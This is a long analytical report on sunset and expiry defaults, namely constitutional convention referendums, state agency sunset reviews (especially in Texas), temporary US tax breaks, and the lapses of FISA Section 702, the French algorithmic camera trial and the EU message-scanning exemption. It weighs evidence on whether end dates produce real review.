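In 2017, New Yorkers rejected a constitutional convention by 83 percent to 17, the heaviest defeat in concon.info's list. Lewis and colleagues studied why, using two statewide surveys of registered voters during the campaign. They found that voters were trying to limit their potential losses from a convention, and that three things led them to avoid risk: how the campaigns framed the question, which positions political leaders and organisations took, and what voters themselves stood to gain or lose. The surveys cover one campaign in one state, and it is hard to tell from such surveys whether voters followed the organisations they trusted or already agreed with them.

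Caution makes sense because a convention can change so much. In New York and eight of the other states, nobody can limit its agenda, so a voter who wants to change one article has to put all the others at risk. Todd Pettys, a law professor at the University of Iowa, told Iowa Public Radio (2020) that delegates could rewrite anything from the courts to individual rights, and that a convention is appropriate only for people who think the system is "fundamentally broken".

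Opponents on a single issue may both vote against a convention. In Michigan in 2026, Planned Parenthood and Right to Life both opposed one, four years after the state's voters added abortion rights to the constitution. Suppose both groups thought a convention was as likely to strengthen those rights as to remove them. If each would mind a loss more than it would value an equal gain, both would prefer no convention. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s* recounts a local newspaper's 2010 report that political rivals each feared the other would take over the convention.

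Supporters of conventions can answer that voters must approve the final document, a safeguard that an interviewee in Detroitisit also stressed. The safeguard is weaker if the whole text goes to a single vote, as Pettys expected, because voters might have to accept a clause they dislike to get one they want. A convention can avoid this by splitting its proposals, as Iowa's did in 1857. Voters narrowly approved the new constitution, and on a separate question 85 percent voted against removing the word "white" from it.

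A coalition of labour, business and advocacy groups paid for much of the campaign against the Michigan convention, spending nearly $3 million (House 2026, *Michigan elections*). The coalition, Protect MI Constitution from Special Interests, argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests alter the constitution radically, perhaps overturning provisions that voters had approved.

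The members' fear of capture may be sincere and also serve their interests, because a group that has already won protection in a constitution has more to lose from reopening it than a group that has won nothing. Legislators have a similar motive. Benjamin points out that two centuries of changes to state constitutions have mostly reduced the power of legislatures, and quotes the political scientist Albert Sturm's view that legislatures are natural enemies of unlimited conventions. Self-protection by legislators is the most plausible explanation for Oklahoma's missing votes. It explains defeats at the polls less well, because voters have also ignored prominent people who wanted a convention. Before New York's vote in 1997, Governor Mario Cuomo had endorsed the idea, a commission had prepared for years and almost every daily newspaper in the state had published an editorial in favour. Only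 37 percent of those who answered the question voted yes.

Voters may also refuse because they are content. A no vote is better evidence of contentment than silence, which Madison was willing to treat as consent, but it shows only that people prefer the existing text to an unknown replacement. New Yorkers do not seem to have been content in 1997. Benjamin describes low confidence in government, a gridlocked legislature and a state budget that had been late thirteen years in a row.

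Voters in some states have an easier way than a convention to get the changes they want. On the day Michigan rejected a convention, its voters approved an initiative to ban campaign spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors. Benjamin counts six states that have automatic convention questions and also let citizens propose constitutional amendments by initiative. Voters there can pursue one change at a time, so they give up less by refusing a convention. New Yorkers can't propose amendments this way but have still refused a convention, so fear of an unlimited agenda better explains their refusal.

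A convention limited to one or two subjects would be less frightening, but if the legislature chose those subjects, it could leave out its own powers.

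## American agencies and tax breaks that end unless renewed

In many American states, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. This default is the opposite of the one for constitutional conventions, where the old constitution stays in force if voters refuse to call one. Congress has also put end dates on dozens of tax breaks and some very large tax cuts. Legislators renew most of the agencies and tax breaks, but they study the agencies far more closely first.

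### The spread and repeal of state sunset laws

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a history prepared for Congress, traces the idea to William O. Douglas, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s. Douglas told President Franklin Roosevelt that the government should abolish all agencies within ten years of creating them, because the industries they regulated would otherwise capture them. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt roared with delight at the suggestion but never acted on it.

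The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, took up the idea after struggling to reform the state's regulators, and Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By 1982, 36 states had one. In 1978, the United States Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have made Congress review most federal programmes at least once every ten years, but the bill never became law.

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a Common Cause survey, reports that states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976, ended almost one in five and changed one in three. A third of the states also noticed agencies improving themselves before a review. Common Cause had campaigned for these laws, and the officials who ran the reviews filled in the questionnaires, so their favorable accounts deserve some caution. The number of closures can also mislead because it may include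 agencies that had already stopped operating. Of the sixteen agencies Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was still operating.

Some legislatures had more agencies to review than they could study. In 1977, Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did much the same the next year. Colorado's legislators considered repealing their sunset law in 1981, but voted two to one to keep it and lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten. North Carolina dropped automatic termination that year. By 1990, twelve of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. In a study McMurtry quotes, Richard Kearney blames the cost of reviews, intense lobbying, low public participation and disappointment at how few agencies closed. McMurtry counts at least 18 states that had active sunset laws in 2002.

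Closures later became rarer in most places. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from eleven states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws reviewed, but 79 of these were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 they reviewed.

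### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and has one of the better-regarded programmes. Its Sunset Advisory Commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appoints half of the twelve members, and the speaker of the House appoints the rest. The public members cannot be lobbyists or people regulated by an agency due for review.

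The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over the next twelve years. The process takes almost two years:

1. By September of the odd-numbered year before the review is due, the agency reports on its own performance. Agencies with a 2027 date had to do this in 2025.
2. The commission's staff investigate, take confidential comments and publish a report. They ask whether Texas still needs the agency and whether less restrictive rules would protect the public as well. They also check how the agency oversees any artificial intelligence it uses.
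3. The commission holds a public hearing on the report and votes at a second meeting on what to recommend.
4. The legislature considers a bill to continue the agency, usually for twelve years. Legislators can change or remove the commission's recommendations.
5. If no bill passes, the agency closes. It normally keeps its powers for up to a year while it winds up its business.

The law keeps a closed agency's bonds and contracts in force, and the governor must name another agency to honour them. This partly addresses Madison's worry about property rights.

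Even with the year of grace, the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was in danger in 2017, when the legislature's regular session ended without a bill to renew it. A group of conservative House members had blocked a bill to extend several agencies. Community Impact (2017) reported that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick then used the renewal to press the House for limits on property tax increases and a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. When the House did not meet his demands, he let the renewal fail so that the governor would have to call a special session.

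Nobody in this dispute wanted to abolish the medical board. The board could have continued for another year, but the act governing medical practice would have expired on 1 September, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. A former director of the commission told The Texas Tribune (2017) that without the law "anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor". A drafter who wants a safe wind-down therefore has to keep the agency's rules in force during it, as well as the agency itself.

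The governor called the session and added about twenty other proposals to the agenda. On 11 August the House unanimously approved the renewals, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and the governor signed them the same day. Patrick had won a second chance to pass the bathroom and property tax bills, but the threat to the medical board did not win him the votes, and the bills failed. Texas had already needed a special session in 2009, after a similar failure put the Department of Transportation at risk.

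In 2025 the Texas legislature passed neither of the bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, which the staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission had found passive and without a clear direction. A separate law kept the lottery running but moved it to the state's licensing department, banned services that buy tickets on customers' behalf, and gave the programme its own end date in 2029.

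### How far to trust the Texas figures

The commission says that Texas has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes since 1977, abolished 42 (7 percent) and consolidated 54 (9 percent). The number of abolitions depends on how the commission defines them. It reported 44 abolished agencies in 2001, two more than it does now, although Baugus and Bose found that Texas eliminated 14 between 2006 and 2013. The commission has presumably reclassified some closures as consolidations.

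It also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue. McMurtry reports earlier claims of a higher return on each dollar spent on reviews, as do Baugus and Bose.

| Period | Claimed savings and revenue | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 2001 | $719.9 million | $42.50 |
| 27 years to 2009 | $783.7 million | $27 |
| 1985 to 2025 | $1.1 billion | $17 |

The first two periods begin at about the same time. If the methods did not change, the reviews between 2001 and 2009 saved about $64 million and cost about $12 million, a return of only about $5.50 per dollar spent. The largest savings probably came early, when reviewers were looking at many agencies for the first time.

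These totals are also forecasts. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) projects just over $135 million in savings over five years from the latest round. All of this depends on the $151 million that staff expect the prison department to save, mostly by placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. The other changes have a net cost, and the whole package costs Texas $1.8 million in its first two years. The legislature has required the department to plan for faster placements, but the department has not yet achieved them.

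Even if the savings arrive, an end date may not have been necessary, because the legislature could have ordered the same changes after an ordinary audit. In the latest round, nine of the twelve bodies under review would have stayed open even if no bill had passed. The commission still made recommendations for most of those nine, so a scheduled review can be useful without a threat of closure. The threat may still make legislators find time for the bill, as it did in 2017.

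### Studies of spending and growth

Comparing states with and without sunset laws avoids relying on the agencies' own estimates. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on state spending and employment and concluded that states with these laws spent less while providing more services. He attributes this mainly to closer oversight by legislators and only slightly to closing obsolete agencies. The effect was strongest in states that reviewed all their agencies. However, Baugus and Bose point out that the difference in average spending was small and not statistically significant before Waller adjusted for other differences between states, so his conclusion depends on how he made those adjustments.

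Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, compared procedures for controlling regulation across all fifty states. They found that sunset provisions did the most to limit regulation, ahead of requirements to estimate a rule's costs before adopting it. The result concerns the amount of regulation, which a state could reduce by losing useful rules as well as bad ones.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) estimates that sunset provisions raised states' annual output per person by $14,000, or 59.8 percent. Using data from 1963 to 2021, the study compares changes in income after a state adopted the provisions with changes over the same years in states that had not. It assumes that incomes in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

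This is hard to believe, since the savings Texas claims over forty years come to about $35 per current resident. Most of the states passed their laws between 1976 and 1982, when high oil prices were enriching several of them, including Texas and Alaska, so the two groups may well have been following different trends. Quandt's later summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, gives a lower figure of 27 percent within ten years. It adds that the estimate falls considerably when the researchers drop states without a good match, and that some groups of states show losses.

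They also compared individual states with weighted combinations of similar ones. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 a person. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, Tennessee's system is unusually strict, with new administrative rules expiring within about a year unless the legislature renews them. The institute, where Quandt works, suggests that sunset laws mainly produce a one-time clear-out, which fits the falling returns in Texas. But a single state is weak evidence for the size of the gain, since many other things happened in Tennessee after it adopted the system in 1991.

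### Why Congress writes tax cuts that expire

Congress often puts an end date on a tax cut because of its own budget rules. A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any part of such a bill that would add to the deficit after the years the budget covers, usually ten. Keeping that part then takes 60 votes. Taxgirl's *Taxes From A To Z 2020* (2020) explains that a party with only a bare majority therefore has to make its tax cuts temporary.

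According to Gale and Orszag's *Sunsets in the Tax Code* (2003), expiring tax provisions were small until the tax cut of 2001, almost all of which was due to expire at the end of 2010. Congress extended it for two years. In January 2013 it made most of the cuts permanent but let the top income tax rate return from 35 percent to 39.6 percent for single people earning more than $400,000. President Barack Obama wanted higher taxes on the rich, but the Republican-controlled House was unlikely to repeal a permanent cut. Because the cuts were temporary, everybody's taxes would rise if nobody acted, so he could refuse to renew the part he opposed.

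In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut taxes on companies and individuals. They made the lower corporate rate permanent but set most of the individual cuts to expire after 2025, two years before the budget period closed. This satisfied the Byrd rule and helped keep the official ten-year cost below the $1.5 trillion limit Congress had set for the bill.

By 2025 Republicans again held the presidency and both houses. If the individual cuts had lapsed, tax rates would have risen for most households and the standard deduction, the amount most people can earn before paying income tax, would have roughly halved. Congress made most of the cuts permanent in a law that President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025, almost six months before the deadline. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

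Senate Republicans got permanent tax cuts past the Byrd rule by measuring their cost from a starting point that assumed the 2017 cuts would continue anyway, so extending them counted as costing nothing. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law. Measured from the Senate's starting point, the same bill reduced deficits by about half a trillion. The Senate had counted the cuts as ending in 2025 when it passed them in 2017, then counted them as already permanent in 2025, so the figures used to enforce its budget rules did not include the cost of continuing them at either vote.

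After the 2017 tax law passed, Kysar argued in *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process* that budget rules distort tax laws and that pressure to pass tax laws weakens the budget rules. The 2025 law fits both parts of her argument. It also created new temporary tax breaks, including deductions for tips and overtime pay that end after 2028.

### The research credit

Congress created the tax credit for business research in 1981 to run until the end of 1985, and extended it about sixteen times before making it permanent in December 2015. Some extensions came after the credit had lapsed. Congress usually made these retroactive, but it never restored the credit for the year from July 1995 to June 1996.

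Like the research credit, many other tax breaks ended unless Congress renewed them. *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) counts more than fifty that Congress had neither made permanent nor repealed. In December 2014 Congress renewed the research credit and many of the others for 2014 only. The president signed the law on 19 December, so the credit expired again twelve days later. A company could claim it for research it had already done that year, but the renewal could hardly have encouraged that research.

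The official cost of making the credit permanent was more than $100 billion over ten years, while extending it for one year cost roughly a tenth as much. Congress could therefore keep choosing the cheaper bill, even though most members expected to pass another one later.

### Whether end dates attract lobbying

Rebecca Kysar sees a further reason why legislators like temporary tax breaks. A group can stop lobbying for a break once it is permanent, but has to return to Congress whenever a temporary one is about to expire, and legislators can expect its attention and donations each time. Her *Lasting Legislation* (2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws, partly because they also disrupt planning. Viswanathan's *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (2007) similarly argues that legislators intend many temporary provisions to be permanent, use the end dates to get around budget limits,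 and then profit from lobbyists' uncertainty about renewal.

An end date on a tax break spreads a group's payments over time, so later legislators also get a share, but it does not necessarily raise the total. Suppose a break is worth $10 million a year to a company that discounts future money at 5 percent. A permanent break is worth $200 million today. A two-year break is worth about $18.6 million, but an endless series of two-year breaks is also worth $200 million. The company may pay more in total for temporary breaks if it doubts that a "permanent" one would last, because it would then pay less up front for the permanent one.

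The end date also makes legislators' threats more credible when they demand donations in exchange for keeping a tax break. They would need a majority to repeal a permanent break, but an expiring one ends if they do nothing.

The argument that expiring tax breaks lead companies to lobby and donate more rests mostly on incentives. A good test would compare companies whose breaks expire with similar companies whose breaks are permanent, and see whether the first group lobbied and donated more as each expiry date approached. Some evidence comes from state agencies. In the Common Cause survey, a third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals about sunset reviews, and 70 percent said public hearings usually drew 25 people or fewer. Legislators in most states usually followed the reviewers' advice. When they rejected it, the officials who answered said the main reason was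 pressure from professional associations.

This evidence supports the claim that renewal dates attract organised groups, and that these groups sometimes get what they want. It does not show that legislators set the dates to collect donations. Congress's decision to make the research credit permanent counts somewhat against that motive, because it removed a reliable reason for companies to return. Budget rules explain the short extensions at least as well as a desire for donations does.

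### Learning and fiscal restraint

Gersen favours temporary laws where legislators still have much to learn, and also because they limit the damage from a mistake. Suppose a new programme is equally likely to benefit or cost the public $10 million a year. If nobody can repeal it for twenty years, its expected value is zero, ignoring interest. If it expires after five years and legislators renew it only if it works, the expected value rises to $75 million, because they keep a good programme for another fifteen years and drop a bad one.

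The research credit gives this argument some support. At first the credit was 25 percent of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. Spending an extra $100 earned a credit of $25, but it also raised the average by $33.33 in each of the next three years, which cost the company $8.33 of credit each time. Leaving interest aside, a company whose spending stayed above its average gained no credit overall from the extra research. When Congress renewed the credit in 1989, it replaced the moving average with a base that new research spending did not raise.

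Congress could have fixed a permanent credit too, but the deadline gave it an occasion to do so. It probably learned much less from the frequent renewals that followed. A one-year extension passed in December leaves no time to find out whether the previous one worked. Auerbach notes in *Red sails in the sunset* that legislators originally put end dates on small provisions they thought worth revisiting. Gersen's argument suits those small provisions better than a huge tax cut that expires because its supporters had only 51 votes.

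George Yin, a law professor and former chief of staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, argued in 2009 that temporary laws could restrain spending and tax cuts. Official estimates usually cover ten years, so a permanent tax cut costing $10 billion a year appears to cost $100 billion when Congress passes it, and Congress never has to vote on the cost of later years. If the cut expires every ten years, each renewal comes with a new $100 billion estimate, and over thirty years legislators would have to consider the full $300 billion.

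Kysar replies that legislators can evade this restraint when political pressure is strong enough. They can renew a popular break one year at a time without raising other taxes to pay for it, or change how they count the cost. The Senate's choice of starting point in 2025 strongly supports her reply, because it removed the cost that Yin wanted legislators to see. Obama's success in 2013 better supports Yin. An end date can restrain a tax cut when someone with a veto is willing to let part of it lapse, but it does little when the cut's supporters control the renewal and the accounting.

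### Evidence, attention and the cost of a lapse

State reviewers have to assess whether an agency is still useful. In Texas they work for the legislature. *The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, explains that Colorado's reviewers work in the executive department that oversees the state's regulators. In both states, someone other than the agency prepares a report before the vote. Congress gets an estimate of how much revenue a tax break will cost, but no comparable system requires anyone to judge whether each expiring break works. Companies that receive a break will readily offer their own judgement. When surveillance powers are due to expire, the agencies that want to keep them hold much of the evidence.

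Few people outside an industry notice when a licensing board or a business tax credit is about to expire. The expiration of the 2017 individual tax cuts drew wider attention because the cuts affected most households and both parties campaigned on them for years. That attention made the deadline harder to miss but did not lead to closer study of the cuts.

Agencies and tax breaks also differ in who loses when they lapse. If a medical board closes, patients may lose protection from unqualified doctors, and doctors lose a licence that keeps competitors out. Both groups have reason to want the board renewed, even if its rules are too strict. If a research credit ends, the companies that claim it lose money and the Treasury gains. A credit costing $10 billion a year is about $67 for each of the roughly 150 million American tax returns, too little to make most people campaign against it, while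 each company that claims it may have millions of dollars at stake.

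## Surveillance powers with end dates in the United States, France and the European Union

Legislatures often grant surveillance powers in a hurry and give them an end date so that legislators will have to review them when things are calmer. Three such powers have lapsed since March 2025: American agencies' authority to collect foreigners' messages, a French trial of software that watches crowds, and a European Union exemption that lets companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers have since revived the French trial and the EU exemption. Congress has not renewed the American statute, but the agencies are still collecting messages.

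### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies require phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Under the older parts of the act, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead approved general rules once a year for choosing targets and handling their data, and the agencies picked the targets. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

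The programme also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with a target. The FBI can search this material for a particular American's messages without a warrant, and most of the argument over renewal has been about these searches.

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a six-month law. It lapsed in February 2008, and that July Congress passed Section 702, to run until the end of 2012.

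| Renewal | New end date | What reformers won | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing | The Senate voted down amendments for more disclosure and a shorter term |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | The FBI needed a court order to read what it found about Americans in some ordinary criminal cases | The House rejected a broad warrant rule, 183 to 233 |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Nothing | Congress put the extension in the annual defence bill |
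| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | FBI approval rules in statute, a ban on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and a term of two years instead of five | A warrant rule failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212, and more kinds of company had to help |
| April 2026, twice | 30 April, then 12 June | Nothing | Both extensions left out a warrant rule |

In 2012 legislators knew very little about the surveillance programme they were renewing. They rejected several amendments, including one that asked for any estimate of how many Americans' messages the programme had collected. Six months later Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents that showed its scale. By 2024 legislators knew much more, because the surveillance court had published opinions describing improper FBI searches for information on racial justice protesters, thousands of donors to a congressional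 campaign, and others. That year reformers in the House came within one vote of passing a warrant requirement.

The new court orders they won in 2018 achieved little, since the FBI went years without applying for one. The 2024 changes look more substantial, although they mostly wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. The law therefore cannot explain the whole fall in the FBI's count of its searches for Americans' data, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The count rose to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to reform its practices beforehand, as some state agencies did before a sunset review, but the published court opinions gave it a reason to do so regardless of the deadline.

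### The lapse of June 2026

*Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) suggested that the success of the 2024 reforms might win support for renewing Section 702 without further changes. President Trump wanted such a renewal for 18 months. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the House rejected both that and a five-year renewal in April 2026, so Congress moved the end date from 20 to 30 April.

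On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. It would have increased the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about searches for Americans' data, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill stalled in the Senate. On 30 April, hours before the statute's second deadline that month, Congress passed another short extension, to 12 June, which cleared the House by 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

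By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reported that House Democratic leaders said they could not vote for it "without significant reforms". On 11 June the House voted down another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats against it. The statute lapsed at the end of the following day. Five days later Trump announced that he would not approve a renewal unless it was accompanied by an unrelated bill on elections and voter identification.

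This was partly a judgement about who would use the power, and only to a small extent a review of whether the programme works or has adequate safeguards. Legislators can reasonably consider who will use a power, but under a permanent statute they would have had no practical way to act on that judgement, because the president could have vetoed a repeal. Elbridge Gerry made this argument for end dates in 1789.

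### How collection outlasts the statute

The statute allowed the court to approve the programme's rules for a year, and under those rules the government could issue directives obliging companies to hand over data. Under a transition clause, any approval or directive in force when the statute lapses continues until its own expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026).

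So if the court approves a set of rules before the statute lapses, collection can continue until that approval expires. The court last approved rules in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the statute lapsed.

If Congress had let the statute lapse on 20 April, collection could have continued until 17 March 2027. The two short extensions therefore added no collection time, but they postponed any legal challenge from the companies. The government decides when to apply for the court's approval, so it could also seek new approval just before a lapse and continue collecting for almost a full year afterwards.

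Some legislators doubted that the companies would cooperate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said no court had tested the theory, according to The Washington Times (2026). His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, said companies had warned Congress in 2024 that they would stop complying if they lost the statute's protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service points out that the transition clause preserves this protection and the government's right to ask the court to enforce a directive. The court had considered a similar clause in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired, and held that it could still enforce directives issued under that law. Himes's claim was therefore too strong, though the 2008 ruling concerned an earlier statute, and the appeals court that upheld the result did not address this point.

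The transition clause addresses Madison's objection about a sudden gap, much as Texas does by giving a closing agency up to a year to wind up its business. It also removes much of the pressure an end date is supposed to create. Before the lapse, the Speaker of the House warned that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators were in no rush to act, probably in part because collection had continued.

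Congress has written narrower clauses. When three other counterterrorism powers lapsed in March 2020, agencies could keep using them only for investigations that had already begun or offences that had already occurred. Such a clause lets officials finish existing work but restricts the power from the day it lapses.

After 17 March 2027 the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. They could hardly get 350,000 such orders, and many of the present targets would probably not meet the probable cause standard. In June the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president signed such an order, part of the programme might continue without the statute or the court.

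The court's date has in effect replaced the statutory one, and the two sides want different Congresses to vote before then. Himes and Warner want to renew the statute before the new Congress meets in January, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Privacy groups want to wait because they expect more support for a warrant rule in the new Congress. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of these groups opposes attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

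### The French camera trial

In May 2023 the French parliament authorised a trial of software that analyses images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The 2024 Paris Olympics prompted the trial, but it was to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended.

The software alerts a human operator when it detects one of eight things listed in a government decree:

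- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd that is too dense
- a sudden crowd movement
- someone entering a closed area
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way

The law did not allow facial recognition.

Parliament also required an evaluation, so legislators had independent evidence to consider before any renewal. The evaluation committee, chaired by the senior jurist Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that performance varied greatly with the type of detection, the place and the position of the cameras. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas or going the wrong way. Its results on crowd density were uneven because it struggled to count very large numbers of people. It also had difficulty with sudden crowd movements and did badly on abandoned objects. At the national railway company, 62 percent of 270 alerts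 were false alarms, and staff judged only 21 relevant. The committee found no convincing results for weapons or fires.

These findings would have supported a narrower trial, limited to the kinds of detection that worked. Legislators instead tried to extend the whole trial by amending a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down the amendment on 24 April 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against the cameras, the Council held that the amendment did not have even an indirect link to the original bill. The Council ruled on parliamentary procedure and did not decide whether the software was useful or whether another extension would violate privacy. Because the original end date had passed, the trial no longer had a legal basis.

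The government next tried to extend the trial through a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by Socialist deputies to remove the extension from the bill, failed. In a committee debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one supporter of the extension argued that the first trial had been too short to show what the technology could do, but also said that an experiment should not go on forever. Parliament revived the trial until 31 December 2027, two years before the Olympics.

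In July 2026, seventeen months before the trial was due to end, the French parliament passed a broad law on public order, known as RIPOST, so it did not have to reconsider the trial in 2027. The law extended the trial to 31 December 2030, according to the government's amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, all Green deputies, proposed keeping the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, as RTL (2026) reported.

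The new law also covers more places. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that police could previously use the software only around particular events, usually for a few weeks. They can now use it near buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, including those permanently at risk. Each permit lasts up to three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group argues that this allows almost permanent surveillance, and that calling each step an experiment has prevented a real public debate about the steps taken together.

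Unclear first results could justify extending the trial, but they do not explain why parliament kept the types of detection that had already done badly, or why it expanded a trial whose value was still in doubt. If the trial lasts until the end of 2030, it will have run for more than seven years, with a gap after the first end date, instead of the original 22 months.

### The European exemption for scanning messages

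The European Union's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020 its rules, which already covered traditional phone companies, began to apply to webmail and messaging apps. This made it doubtful whether these services could lawfully scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that allowed, but did not require, companies to scan.

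The exemption was due to end on 3 August 2024, and lawmakers hoped to agree on a permanent law by then. They did not, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. The permanent law was still unfinished as that date approached, and the European Commission proposed extending the exemption by another two years.

On 11 March the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103 to extend the exemption until August 2027, but only for targeted scanning and not for end-to-end encrypted messages (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*). The Council, which represents the member governments, wanted the Commission's proposal without amendment. Talks between the two failed on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the proposal, and the exemption lapsed.

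EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), an account by a network of digital rights groups that opposed the exemption, describes how it came back. The governments sent the proposal to Parliament for a second reading, a rarely used stage at which a text passes unless a majority of all members votes to reject or amend it. Supporters also used an urgency procedure to skip the committee stage and hold the vote at the last session before the summer break, when more than a hundred members were absent.

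| Vote | Against the exemption | For the exemption | Needed to reject it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 311 | 228 | More votes against than for | It lapsed |
| July 2026 | 314 | 276 | About 360 votes against | It returned |

The number of opponents hardly changed. Another 17 members abstained in July, according to CyberInsider, so opponents had 52 percent of the votes cast but needed about 59 percent. Absent members in effect counted in favour of the exemption, much as blank ballots in Hawaii count against a constitutional convention.

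The same rule blocked changes that most voting members wanted. An amendment to limit scanning to specific suspects failed despite a vote of 322 to 255 in favour. Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Commission and the Council accepted the exclusion. The new exemption began on 31 July 2026 and ends on 3 April 2028.

The lapse led to a real concession on encryption, which the Council had refused in March, but the deadline was only part of the reason. Supporters of the exemption could change the default from expiry to adoption, so opponents then needed far more votes than in March to get the same result. A sunset clause gives opponents little security if supporters can choose the renewal procedure after the date has passed.

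Scanning probably did not stop during the four months without an exemption. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue to take voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). The announcement does not show how much they scanned, and smaller companies may have behaved differently. In 2020, by contrast, Meta, then called Facebook, had stopped scanning. EDRi wrote in an August headline that the companies could scan messages "again", which was legally accurate but may wrongly suggest that they had stopped.

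In the United States, the transition clause still required companies to hand over data. Companies in Europe lost their legal protection, and at least some seem to have judged that the risk of a penalty was small or worth taking. An end date can stop a practice that runs on private companies' computers only if regulators or courts enforce the lapse.

### Whether end dates force a review

Supporters of sunset clauses claim that an end date makes legislators reconsider emergency powers once the emergency has passed. Critics reply that it mainly reassures doubtful legislators, which makes the powers easier to enact, and that renewal then becomes routine.

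Research on counterterrorism laws gives the critics considerable support. In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), the political scientist John Finn doubts that end dates have produced the careful review their sponsors promised. The legal scholar Emily Berman has similar doubts in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013). One difficulty is that the agencies using a secret power control most of the information legislators would need to judge it. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) compares the United States, Britain and Canada, where experience differed enough that neither the sponsors' claim nor the critics' holds everywhere.

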